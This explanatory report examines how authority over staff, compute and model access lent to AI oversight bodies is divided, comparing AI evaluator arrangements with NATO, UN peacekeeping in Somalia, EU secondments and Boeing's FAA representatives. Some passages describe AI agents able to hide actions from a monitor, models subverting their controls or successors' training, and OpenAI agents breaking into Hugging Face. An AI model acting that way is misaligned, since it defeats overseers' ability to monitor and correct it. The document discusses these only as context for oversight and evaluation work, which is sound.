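# Shared authority over staff and compute lent to AI oversight bodies

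## What is lent, who lends it, and what the lender keeps

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and a small set of outside organisations checks them. Governments run some of these organisations, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Others are nonprofits, such as METR, which tests what AI models can do without human help and how they misbehave. An *oversight body* is any organisation outside an AI company that tests, audits or sets standards for it, whether public, nonprofit or run by several companies. Few oversight bodies have everything they need in-house. They rely on people paid by other organisations, computing power in someone else's data centre, and models that the developer can cut off, so two organisations have a say over the same person or machine.

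On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced one such arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside assessors. One is Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months. Apollo gave no start date, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* noted. The six will look for what Apollo calls subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of its successors. They want to know whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can draw it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

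Apollo's six people could do none of this with only their own resources. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's list of what it will supply for the first stage: selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), training data, test results, monitoring records, and "the tools and compute" for independent testing. Compute is processing power, mostly on specialised chips. OpenAI will also make some of its researchers available to explain the context.

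Apollo and OpenAI lend to each other. Apollo contributes six people, who remain its employees. OpenAI contributes models, machines and some of its researchers' time, and it continues to own the models and machines and employ the researchers.

The *home organisation* employs the lent person or owns the lent compute, and can take them back. The *host body* is the organisation in which the lent person works, or which uses the lent compute. Apollo is the home organisation of the six evaluators, and OpenAI is their host body. OpenAI is the home organisation for the models and the compute, and Apollo is the host body. The work can continue only while both loans last, because an evaluator inside OpenAI can't test anything without a checkpoint to query.

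A *secondment* is a temporary posting in which a person works for a host body while remaining an employee of the home organisation. The host usually takes over *day-to-day direction*, the power to set the person's tasks and supervise the work. The home organisation's *retained powers* cover pay, promotion, discipline and *recall*, which is the withdrawal of lent staff, compute or model access before the work is complete.

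An *embedded evaluator* is a person whom an outside evaluator employs and who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. This resembles a secondment, but the most important difference is who should set the tasks. In an ordinary secondment the host does, as when a hospital borrows an accountant to do its books. If OpenAI set an evaluator's tasks in the same way, it would be directing its own inspection, so an embedded evaluator ought to take direction from the outside employer. OpenAI describes roughly this arrangement in its account of its agreement with METR, which thezvi also reproduces. METR would set its own priorities and choose its own experiments, but within one selected training run and on agreed terms of access.

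The label doesn't guarantee it, though. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, is another of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, and its staff will help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says this work is mainly for its own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right, because debugging a training run is the host's job even when outsiders do it.

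Some researchers, including Charnock, Williams and colleagues in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), reserve the word "embedded" for evaluators with employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documentation. OpenAI's pilots fall short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff talk to each other. The definition above concerns only who employs the evaluator and where the evaluator works, not how much access the evaluator has.

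### What stays with the owner

A lender of staff keeps the usual powers of an employer. Apollo decides what its six evaluators earn, whether to promote them, and whether to recall them early.

Loans of models and compute are less familiar than loans of staff, because the owner can lend a small part and keep the rest. OpenAI chooses which models and records an assessor sees, and it can also keep the equipment. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a review at OpenAI in which visiting researchers worked on devices that OpenAI issued and that never left the building. UA.News reported that, in Apollo's case, OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

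A host may also claim powers over people it does not employ. OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). This gives the company a veto over who examines it. A company that gives outsiders access to unreleased models has an obvious security reason to want a veto, but it could also use it to keep out an evaluator it found troublesome.

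### Three forms of loan

Loans to oversight work come in three main forms, which differ in what moves and in which direction.

| Form of loan | Home organisation | Host body | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff working for a joint body | The AI company | A body that several companies run | Specialists from member companies contributing to the Frontier Model Forum |
| An evaluator's staff working inside a company | The evaluator | The AI company | METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI, July to August 2026 |
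| A company's compute or model access for an outside body | The AI company | The outside body | OpenAI worked with the US government's testing centre on the security of ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 |

The Frontier Model Forum is the weakest of these examples. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 as an industry association for AI safety, and said it would draw on its members' technical and operational expertise. The specialists who supply that expertise stay on their companies' payrolls, so it is a loan of a kind. But it is doubtful that this counts as secondment, since a specialist who gives the Forum some hours of advice still reports to a manager at the company and does most of their work there.

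A much clearer case is the completed review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, their two researchers examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). They had access to internal code and documentation and could talk to some technical staff. CNA reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have exploited to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. Outsiders probably could not have found the same flaws, because customers never interact with the monitoring system.

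When a company lends only model access, no staff have to move. The US centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had been evaluating OpenAI's models for more than a year when OpenAI described the partnership in September 2025. The tests covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. In July 2025 the two also began looking for security holes in agent products such as ChatGPT Agent. Britain's AISI works in a similar way. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but kept it from the public, fearing it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

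Such a loan can be quick and useful but still leave the oversight body without important powers and information. AISI has no regulatory power, and the same article reports that its researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained.

The forms also combine. Apollo's pilot puts an evaluator's staff inside a company and lends them the company's models once they are there.

### Who can end it

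A loan is easy to confuse with a gift, a purchase or a change of job, because in each case someone new gets the use of a person or a machine. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask who can end the arrangement.

A home organisation that lends staff or compute can take them back, and the host then has to manage without them. Givers, sellers and former employers don't have this power. A foundation that makes an unconditional grant to an evaluator may decline to give again next year, but it can't take back this year's money. A cloud provider that rents chips to an evaluator for a year at the market price is bound by the contract, and owes the evaluator something if it cuts off access early. When someone changes jobs, the old employer has no further say over their work. Private evaluators are in the host's position today, since AI companies can limit their access and dispense with their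 evaluations, as Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put it.

*Model credits* fall between these. They are a prepaid allowance for using a company's AI models, stated in money but spendable only with that company. Stan Ventures, a marketing firm and so not an ideal source, reports that OpenAI compensates outside assessors with either funding or subsidised compute, and that neither depends on a favourable result. An assessor can spend funding anywhere, but credits have value only while the company honours them. Credits an evaluator has already used are like a gift, because the company cannot take them back, while the unspent balance is like a loan if the company can cancel it.

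Ending the arrangement would also hurt the two sides very differently. The assessment would stop if Apollo called its six people home or OpenAI closed their access, but OpenAI would not have to stop training models in either case. OpenAI also controlled the length of an earlier visit. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI to investigate. They had two days on site at first. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones.

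AISI has hired many former AI company employees, including alumni of OpenAI and Google, and no AI company can order them back. People often describe this arrangement as lending, and some of the employees call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests that they will return. The New York Times reports that many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to join. Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. A person on loan from Anthropic could hardly cut financial ties so completely, because Anthropic would still pay their salary.

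No AI company appears to have published an agreement to lend its safety staff to a government testing institute, though unpublished agreements may exist. Companies do lend governments access to models, and evaluators lend their staff to companies.

### Why oversight bodies borrow

Money is part of the reason. The US testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is allocated $10 million a year. The Associated Press puts that at about one-eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, AISI, which implies about $80 million a year for AISI. The New York Times reports a larger figure for AISI, £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing, but doesn't say what period it covers. It can't be a yearly budget if the one-eighth ratio is right.

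People are even scarcer. AISI has roughly 100 employees and pays them up to £145,000 a year, excluding senior leaders. That is much less than the pay packages its recruits gave up, and only some people will accept such a cut. CAISSI is in a worse position. Its entire yearly allocation would cover only a few people at multimillion-dollar pay, with nothing left for computers. It has also lost staff and has no permanent leader.

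Even with a bigger budget, METR would still have to borrow. It can hire researchers and rent chips, but it can't buy a half-trained model. OpenAI's largest training run exists only inside OpenAI, and OpenAI doesn't sell it. The British government met the same obstacle when it set up its institute. Its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, and that neither governments nor any other outsiders could verify the results.

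For a while, outside evaluators tested the finished product. A company would give them the final version of a model shortly before release, and they would probe it through the same kind of interface that customers use. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. A misaligned model might, for instance, tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs, which testing the model alone cannot establish. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo's main evidence is the Hugging Face attack, in which, by Apollo's account, the trouble arose much earlier in development than any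 final check. Apollo has an interest here because it hopes to do the embedded work itself. Still, the METR and Redwood review supports the argument about controls, because the two researchers found fault with a monitoring system, not a model.

Companies lend voluntarily, and they have their own reasons to do it. When evaluators work on site, the model doesn't have to leave the company, and Charnock and colleagues count stronger security controls among the advantages of this arrangement. But according to CNA, AI firms also worry that on-site evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said its aims in inviting outside testers included building trust and protecting against its own blind spots. By November 2026 it also had a political reason. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported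 that the company presented the new assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary safety pact that leading AI companies made with the Trump administration that September.

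## How authority over a lent person is divided

When one organisation lends an employee to another, authority over that person divides into at least six powers: setting tasks, supervising the work, appraising it, paying for it, disciplining the person and recalling them. The two can share these powers in many ways, and the split largely determines whom the person obeys when the organisations disagree.

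Control over pay and appraisal matters even when someone else sets the tasks, because a lent researcher who expects her own company to decide on her promotion next year has a reason to keep that company happy this year. Supervising is also separate from setting tasks. A host might supervise every hour of a researcher's work and still have no right to give her a different job.

AI companies and evaluators have little experience of dividing authority over lent staff, and they publish few of their contracts. Armies and civil services have lent each other people under written rules for decades. The table compares three cases: a state lends a unit to NATO for a specific mission, a state lends a contingent to a UN peacekeeping force, and a public employer lends an expert to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

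| Power | NATO mission | UN peacekeeping | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting tasks | NATO commander, within agreed limits | UN force commander, within the mandate | Commission |
| Supervising | NATO commander, or a subordinate | UN force commander, through the contingent's own officers | Commission |
| Appraising | State | State | Commission approves the results; employer decides on promotion |
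| Paying | State | State, with some reimbursement from the UN | Employer, often with an allowance from the Commission |
| Disciplining | State | State | Employer, though the Commission can end the posting |
| Recalling | State | State | Employer |

In all three systems, the host directs the lent person's work, and the home organisation pays and disciplines them. The systems differ in how much the host may ask for and whether the home organisation may keep giving instructions during the loan.

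### NATO's levels of command

NATO has very few forces of its own and relies on those its members lend it. Its doctrine distinguishes five levels of authority over those forces, so that everyone knows how much authority a member has handed over.

*Full command* covers every aspect of operations and administration, including pay, promotion and discipline. Only states have it, so a NATO commander never receives it over another country's troops, even in wartime.

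*Operational command* is the most authority a state transfers. The commander may assign missions, deploy units, reassign forces and delegate the lower levels of control. For example, the commander could split a borrowed brigade and give each battalion its own job.

*Operational control* is narrower. The commander may direct the unit only for specific missions or tasks, usually limited by function, time or place, and can't use its parts separately. If a state lends an engineer battalion to repair roads in one province for six months, the commander can choose which roads to repair first but can't assign the engineers to guard prisoners.

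*Tactical command* lets a commander assign tasks to the unit, but only within a mission that a higher authority has already set.

*Tactical control* is the detailed and usually local direction of movements needed to carry out a task that someone else has assigned.

Different people can hold different levels of authority over the same soldiers. In 1993, the United States lent the UN operation in Somalia a quick reaction force of 1,100 soldiers. The force served under the tactical control of General Thomas Montgomery, the UN force's deputy commander, according to *Le Operazioni Interforze e Multinazionali nella Storia Militare*, a collection of papers on military history. Montgomery could direct the soldiers' movements once they were in action, but US Central Command in Florida kept operational control, which meant it decided what they were used for.

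The levels specify whether the host can change the lent person's job or only direct how they do it. A loosely written loan leaves this open. For example, "She will work under your supervision" could mean anything from operational command to tactical control, and the two sides may not discover that they read it differently until they want different things.

### National caveats

A state can also attach conditions to the troops it lends. These conditions, called *national caveats*, limit how, where or against whom a multinational commander may use the troops. Germany, for example, kept most of its soldiers in Afghanistan in the comparatively quiet north.

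Caveats annoy commanders because they shift dangerous work onto the contingents without them. But a caveat known in advance is a fairly benign form of divided authority, since the commander can plan around it. Learning of a limit only when a contingent refuses an order is much worse. Even a complete list of caveats doesn't guarantee that every other order will be obeyed, because some states let their senior officer on the spot refuse a task, which soldiers call playing the red card. One contributor to *Le Operazioni Interforze e Multinazionali nella Storia Militare* praises the American-led coalition that entered Somalia in December 1992 for a chain of command that was as clean as possible given "each nation's ability to say NO at any time".

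A company could attach a caveat in the same way, lending a researcher to a standards body on condition that she never tests the company's own models. This would limit how the standards body could use her, but it would know the limit and could give that work to someone else.

### UN peacekeeping and the Italians in Somalia

The UN claims more authority than NATO does, assuming that it has exclusive control over the deployment of national contingents in a peacekeeping force. The International Law Commission (2011), a UN body of lawyers that drafts rules of international law, points out in *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* that states nevertheless keep disciplinary powers and criminal jurisdiction over their soldiers. The Commission addresses who is legally responsible for what lent troops do, and its answer is based on who actually controlled the act. An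 officer who leads a contingent therefore takes orders from the UN, but his career depends on a ministry at home.

This arrangement broke down publicly in Somalia in 1993. The second UN operation there, UNOSOM II, took over from the American-led coalition in May, and part of its job was to disarm the Somali factions. On 5 June gunmen killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers in an ambush. The UN held the faction leader Mohamed Farah Aideed responsible, and its envoy, the retired American admiral Jonathan Howe, ordered his arrest.

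Italy, the former colonial power in southern Somalia, supplied about 2,400 troops, the third-largest contingent. Its government wanted the UN to negotiate with Aideed. After fighting in Mogadishu on 2 July killed several peacekeepers, including Italians, the Italian government demanded that its commander, General Bruno Loi, have more say in how the UN ran such operations. An Italian official told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that otherwise "we will have to reconsider the situation". On 12 July American helicopters attacked a villa that the UN had identified as Aideed's command centre, killing more than 50 people, according to the Red Cross.

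On 14 July the UN asked Italy to remove Loi. He had refused to obey UN orders until he had cleared them with Rome, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN in Somalia Caught In a Debate Over Force vs. Diplomacy*. It is hard to establish exactly which orders he refused. Kofi Annan, then head of UN peacekeeping, announced the request but declined to explain how Loi had defied the command, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Somali Leaflets Urge Attacks on U.S. Troops*.

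The Italians disputed the charge. General Bruno Buscemi, the army's deputy chief of staff, told reporters that Loi had not disobeyed orders. He said the two sides read the Security Council's mandate differently, and Loi had carried out his orders "nearer to our point of view" (Deseret News, *Italy vows to defy U.N. by retaining general, talking with Somalis*). This defence concedes a lot, because a contingent that follows its own government's reading of the mandate is taking direction from that government, even if it never refuses an order outright. Fabio Fabbri, the defence minister, had a better argument. He told The Independent that the Italians had twice offered to seize Aideed and asked for permission, but the UN command had told them to wait. If that is right, the Italians did put important decisions to the UN first, and had reason to think it handled them badly.

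The UN had little power to enforce its demand. A spokesman for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the Secretary-General, said officials were still discussing whether the UN had any right to dismiss the commander of a national contingent (Pringle 1993, *UN tries to clear up Somalia mess*). Beniamino Andreatta, Italy's foreign minister, learned of the demand from journalists and was "appalled" (Clough 1993, *UN dismisses Italian general in Somalia*). Clough reported soon afterwards that Fabbri had answered the UN with an "absolute refusal". Loi kept his command, and Italian officials said they had always planned to replace him on 1 September.

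Diplomats in Rome, Washington and New York eventually reached a compromise under which the Italians would leave Mogadishu for the countryside on 5 September. Loi called this "the only way we can show we don't agree" (Los Angeles Times, *Italy to Move Troops Out of Somali Capital*, 1993). Many senior American officers in the UN command were relieved to see them go, but other troops had to replace the roughly 800 Italians who had been holding the northern part of the city, one of its calmer areas.

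On the day of the handover, gunmen killed seven Nigerian soldiers who were taking over an Italian checkpoint. The Christian Science Monitor's *Division Within UN Ranks Proves Fatal in Somalia* cited Somali sources who said that the Italians had agreed in July to stop searching for weapons in the area, and that the Nigerians had refused to honour the deal. Nigerian commanders blamed the alleged deal for the attack and accused nearby Italian troops of standing by, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Somali Ambush Kills 7 Nigerian U.N. Soldiers*. The people making these accusations had reasons to make them, but if the accusations are true, the Nigerians died because the Italians had made a separate deal that the rest of the force did not share.

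Troops from countries other than Italy also failed to follow UN orders. Annan said that four or five of the 27 contributing countries had at first refused certain tasks until their capitals approved, though he thought most of these cases had been resolved by then. According to The Independent, Saudi and Kuwaiti troops did not move when the UN commander ordered them to help some Pakistanis under attack. Joe Sills, another UN spokesman, told the newspaper that it was "unacceptable" for any member state to instruct its contingent.

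Annan's optimism looks misplaced in hindsight. The Security Council set up a commission to investigate the attacks on UNOSOM II, and the UN circulated the commission's report as a *Note by the Secretary-General* (June 1994). The commission found that the force commander was "not in effective control" of several contingents, because they "persisted in seeking orders from their home authorities" before carrying out his. It also found that many major operations under the UN flag were entirely outside UN command.

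That second finding is awkward for the United States, whose officers had complained about the Italians. The American quick reaction force answered to commanders in Florida for most purposes. James Dixon, an American naval officer, concluded in his staff college thesis, *United Nations Operation in Somalia II*, that even the commander of the American forces did not have unity of command. The main difference was that the United States had openly reserved its control from the start, while Italy exercised control over troops the UN believed were under its own command.

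Annan was right that "you need unity of command". The UN lacked it because, although on paper it could set Loi's tasks and supervise him, it could not pay, promote, discipline or dismiss him. When his two superiors disagreed, he followed the one that had those powers.

### The European Commission's seconded experts

The European Commission has tried to solve this problem with a rule for seconded national experts, the specialists it borrows from national ministries, central banks and similar bodies. The rule is in its *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008 laying down rules on the secondment* (2008). The Commission has since amended that decision, including in August 2014, but the 2008 text still governed new postings in December 2025, as the Commission's *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2025) confirms.

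The expert's employer keeps paying the salary and remains responsible for social security and pension. The expert must have worked for that employer for at least a year before the posting and must remain its employee throughout. A posting initially lasts six months to two years and can normally be extended to a total of four years.

But the expert may "neither seek nor take instructions" from any government, organisation or person outside the Commission. Because the rule covers seeking instructions as well as taking them, the expert cannot ring the ministry to ask what it thinks, which is close to what Loi did. The rule applies throughout the posting, and the expert owes the Commission loyalty and discretion afterwards as well.

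Besides relying on the expert's sense of duty, the Commission limits what an expert could do for the home ministry. Experts assist the Commission's officials and may not act as managers, even when their own boss is away. They normally attend outside meetings only as part of a delegation led by an official, and they can never commit the Commission to anything on their own. The Commission alone approves the results of their work, and it owns the rights in that work. Before the posting begins, the department asks both the expert and the employer to confirm in writing that they know of no conflict with the planned duties.

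Appraisal is split between the two organisations. The Commission judges whether the work is good enough to use, while the home ministry remains the expert's employer and therefore controls their career. The European External Action Service, the EU's separate diplomatic service, set out in its secondment rules that experts should receive regular feedback on their performance (EEAS, 2014). Feedback from the host probably helps an expert do the job better, but it affects promotion only if the employer chooses to consider it.

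Either side can end a posting with three months' notice. In exceptional circumstances the employer can end it at once if its "essential interests" require this, and the Commission can end it at once if the expert or the employer breaks the rules. The Commission has few, if any, sanctions beyond ending the posting, and it can't demote an expert.

Very few private companies could use this system. To protect its independence from private interests, the Commission takes experts from public administrations and intergovernmental organisations. It can also approve independent universities, non-profit research organisations and other public-sector bodies case by case. Anyone else needs an exceptional authorisation from the member of the Commission responsible for personnel, who must report regularly on such cases. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the makers of the most capable AI models, is part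 of the Commission, so an AI company would need this exceptional authorisation to second a researcher to the office. The conflict of interest would be a good reason to refuse.

### Formal and real authority

All these rules concern who has the right to decide. In practice, someone else often decides because the person with that right knows too little to use it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modeled this in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), where *formal authority* is the right to decide and *real authority* is effective control over the decision.

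In their model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose among several projects. In a loan, the subordinate is the lent person, and the boss is the home organisation if it has kept the final say. The home organisation has a probability *E* of learning what each project would bring, and *E* rises with the effort it puts into finding out. The lent person has a probability *e* of learning the same.

If the home organisation is informed, it picks the option it likes best. If only the lent person is informed, she recommends her own favourite and the home organisation approves it, so her choice prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

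Suppose *e* is 0.8. If the home organisation rarely follows the details, with *E* at 0.2, her choice prevails with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it follows them closely, with *E* at 0.7, the probability falls to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, even though the contract is the same.

The true drop is likely to be bigger, because *e* won't stay at 0.8. Say her favourite option is worth *b* to her, and the home organisation's favourite is worth only a fraction β of that. Her expected benefit is then

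*E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb*,

minus the cost of her effort. An extra unit of *e* brings her (1 − *E*)*b*, so the more closely the home organisation watches, the less she gains from working things out for herself. If the cost of effort is *be*²/2 (a convenient choice for illustration), she sets *e* equal to 1 − *E*. She would then choose 0.8 when *E* is 0.2, but only 0.3 when *E* is 0.7, and the chance that her choice prevails would fall from 0.64 to 0.09. Aghion and Tirole's main point about delegation follows from this. A boss who gives up some control may get a subordinate who tries harder.

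The model assumes that there is only one boss, that each side learns everything or nothing, and that whether one side learns doesn't affect whether the other does. It also assumes that some projects are so bad that nobody would choose a project blindly, and that the two sides' interests overlap enough that an uninformed boss would rather accept the subordinate's suggestion than do nothing.

The last two assumptions are doubtful for oversight work. A company may well prefer no test of its model to one it doesn't understand. It will then refuse any test it doesn't understand, and the researcher will lose her real authority. A lent person also has two bosses. If the host and the home organisation could each overrule her whenever they were informed, and each was informed with probability 0.2, her choice would prevail with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, instead of 0.64.

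### A researcher with two instructions

In a hypothetical case, an AI company called Larch lends a researcher, Ines, to a standards body for six months to test how well advanced AI models can attack computer networks. In the fifth week, the standards body tells her to test a model that Larch has not released, and her manager at Larch tells her to stop. Whose instruction she should follow depends largely on the terms of the loan.

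If the standards body has only the equivalent of tactical control, Larch probably wins the dispute. The body can tell Ines how to run a test that is part of her assignment, but it can't add a new test, so the outcome depends on whether her assignment already covers unreleased models.

If the standards body has operational control, it is in a stronger position. The test fits the function, period and place of the loan, so the order is valid. Larch can't countermand it while Ines remains on loan. Its proper course is to withdraw her, which is more visible and harder to explain than a quiet word from a manager. Operational command would matter only if the standards body wanted to move her to a quite different job.

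A caveat would change the answer under any of these. If Larch had said at the start that Ines could not test its models, the order would exceed the standards body's authority, and the body would have known this before week five. If Larch first mentions the limit in week five, it is doing what several governments did in Somalia.

Under the UN's arrangement, the standards body would claim the sole right to direct Ines, while Larch would still control her pay, promotion and discipline. Larch's instruction would be improper, but Ines would have good reason to follow it. The standards body could ask Larch to replace her, and Larch could refuse, as Italy did.

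Rules like the European Commission's give Ines the clearest answer. She must ignore her manager, and she should not have asked for his opinion. If she finishes the test, the results belong to the standards body. But Larch could invoke its essential interests and recall her the same day. The host's main sanction is to end the secondment, which is what Larch wants, so it would not help. A standards body that expected such a dispute would do better to insist on a notice period with no exceptions, or at least on the right to keep everything Ines had produced before she left.

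All of this assumes that both organisations know what Ines is doing. If Larch hears about the test only after it is finished, it can't use its formal powers in time. If she sends her manager there a weekly summary, Larch can object early, and may not need to, since she will avoid proposing tests she expects it to block. The standards body needs information too, because Ines could satisfy both bosses by running a weak version of the test, and only someone who understood the work could tell. A ban on outside instructions therefore has little effect without limits on what she reports to Larch and a supervisor at the standards body who can judge her work.

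### CAISSI's two reporting lines

The US government's testing centre, CAISSI, now seems to have two sets of superiors. It is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press in November 2026 that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

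A more formal version of the arrangement had surfaced in October. The administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by the technology news site The Information. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage CAISSI. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

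CAISSI's staff aren't on loan between independent organisations. The Commerce Secretary serves at the president's pleasure, so the White House can already get its way by instructing him. An informal line also lets White House officials learn of an awkward result before it reaches anyone else, which in Aghion and Tirole's terms raises *E*, the probability that the principal is informed. CAISSI's staff may then pursue fewer awkward results, even if nobody tells them not to.

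Critics of the change worry that decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons could be politicised, and that officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts to make policy in this area. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, objects more broadly that the administration isn't publicly explaining decisions of "immense public consequence". An informal reporting line makes this harder to correct because it leaves few documents for Congress or journalists to request.

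Supporters reasonably think that closeness to the president could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. One director was hired and fired within days in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been standing in since. A tiny office that senior officials ignore has little independence in practice, whatever its legal position. A single formal transfer to the White House would at least make clear to CAISSI's staff whose instructions to follow, which the informal request does not.

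CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August Congress began to ask why. White House influence is a possible explanation, since Kratsios and Cairncross had received their invitation months earlier, but the turnover in leadership is another. Neither news report offers evidence that the White House altered or blocked a finding.

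## Divided loyalties of lent staff

A lent staff member can favour one of her two organisations without disobeying either. She decides which test to run first, whether an odd result deserves another week of work, and how strongly to word a finding. Most of these choices are too small for either organisation to give orders about.

Ines, a researcher whom the hypothetical company Larch has lent to a standards body, may favour Larch because of her salary, her shares in the company, her hopes of promotion and her planned return. These influences are not equally strong. Her salary gives her a general reason to wish Larch well, but it stays the same whatever her tests find, while the value of her shares could change with the results. If she holds £500,000 of shares and a damaging report would cut their price by 2%, the report would cost her £10,000.

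Ines's career may matter more than her shares. Suppose her next promotion is worth £30,000 a year, and annoying her managers would lower her chance of getting it from 60% to 40%. The expected loss is £6,000 a year, or £30,000 over five years. These invented figures show why rules about shares can miss the larger interest. She also has a non-financial interest, because she will soon share an office with the people whose model she criticised.

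The pull towards the host is mostly social. People who eat lunch together every day tend to see problems the same way. Visitors also depend on the host's staff for information, so an evaluator who needs an engineer's help to read a company's logs has a reason to stay on good terms with that engineer. She may also hope for a job at the company, which can usually offer her far more than a nonprofit or a government does.

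The danger to oversight is that lent staff will favour the company under examination. That company is their home organisation if it lent them to an oversight body, but their host if an evaluator sent them to work there. So remedies for one kind of loan can be useless, or even harmful, for the other.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The best-documented case of loyalty to a home organisation comes from American aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do some certification work on its behalf, under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). At Boeing, these employees were called *authorised representatives*, and they were supposed to represent the FAA's interests when they checked Boeing's designs. They never left Boeing, so this was not quite a secondment, and their loyalty to Boeing was probably stronger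 than it would have been if they had.

In November 2016, while Boeing was seeking certification of its 737 MAX, it surveyed the members of its ODA unit. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress, and the House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority included them in its 2020 *Final Committee Report*. More than 520 members took part. Of the authorised representatives who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, which would be about 200 people if all 520 were representatives who answered the question. Of those who believed they had experienced it, 80% reported it in more than one situation.

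Respondents blamed heavy workloads and tight schedules, among other things. They also complained of their "dual role", because the same person could be both the FAA's representative and Boeing's own expert on the subject. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the committee's investigation, wrote in a letter to colleagues that 29% of respondents worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure.

The survey measured perceptions, so it doesn't show how many approvals the pressure changed. It also didn't compare the representatives with Boeing engineers who had no duties to the FAA and may have felt just as much pressure. But Boeing ran the survey itself, so the results are hard to dismiss as an attack by the company's opponents. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee that 97% of the employees surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. That is not very reassuring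 if more than a quarter feared the consequences of reporting it. His chief engineer, John Hamilton, said that Boeing regularly trained managers in how to treat the representatives, and that the FAA had audited the company's follow-up and agreed with it.

One decision from the following year shows how hard it is for outsiders to recognise divided loyalty. The 737 MAX had an alert to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that the alert worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display, fewer than 20% of them. Boeing decided to delay the fix until 2020, and an authorised representative agreed. Boeing told neither the FAA nor the airlines. The FAA's acting head later wrote that the alert had to work on every aircraft because it was part of the approved design.

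Yet Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the alert was not critical to safety, so the representative may have sincerely thought the delay acceptable, though nobody could tell from the signature alone. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and faulty angle-of-attack readings contributed to both crashes. The committee did not establish that a working alert would have saved either aircraft, but Indonesian investigators concluded that its absence left the first crew less aware of their situation.

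According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee found that one representative had raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but had not passed them to the FAA. The FAA wrote to Boeing in June 2019 and again in March 2020 to investigate possible undue pressure on members of the unit, Claims Journal (2020) reported.

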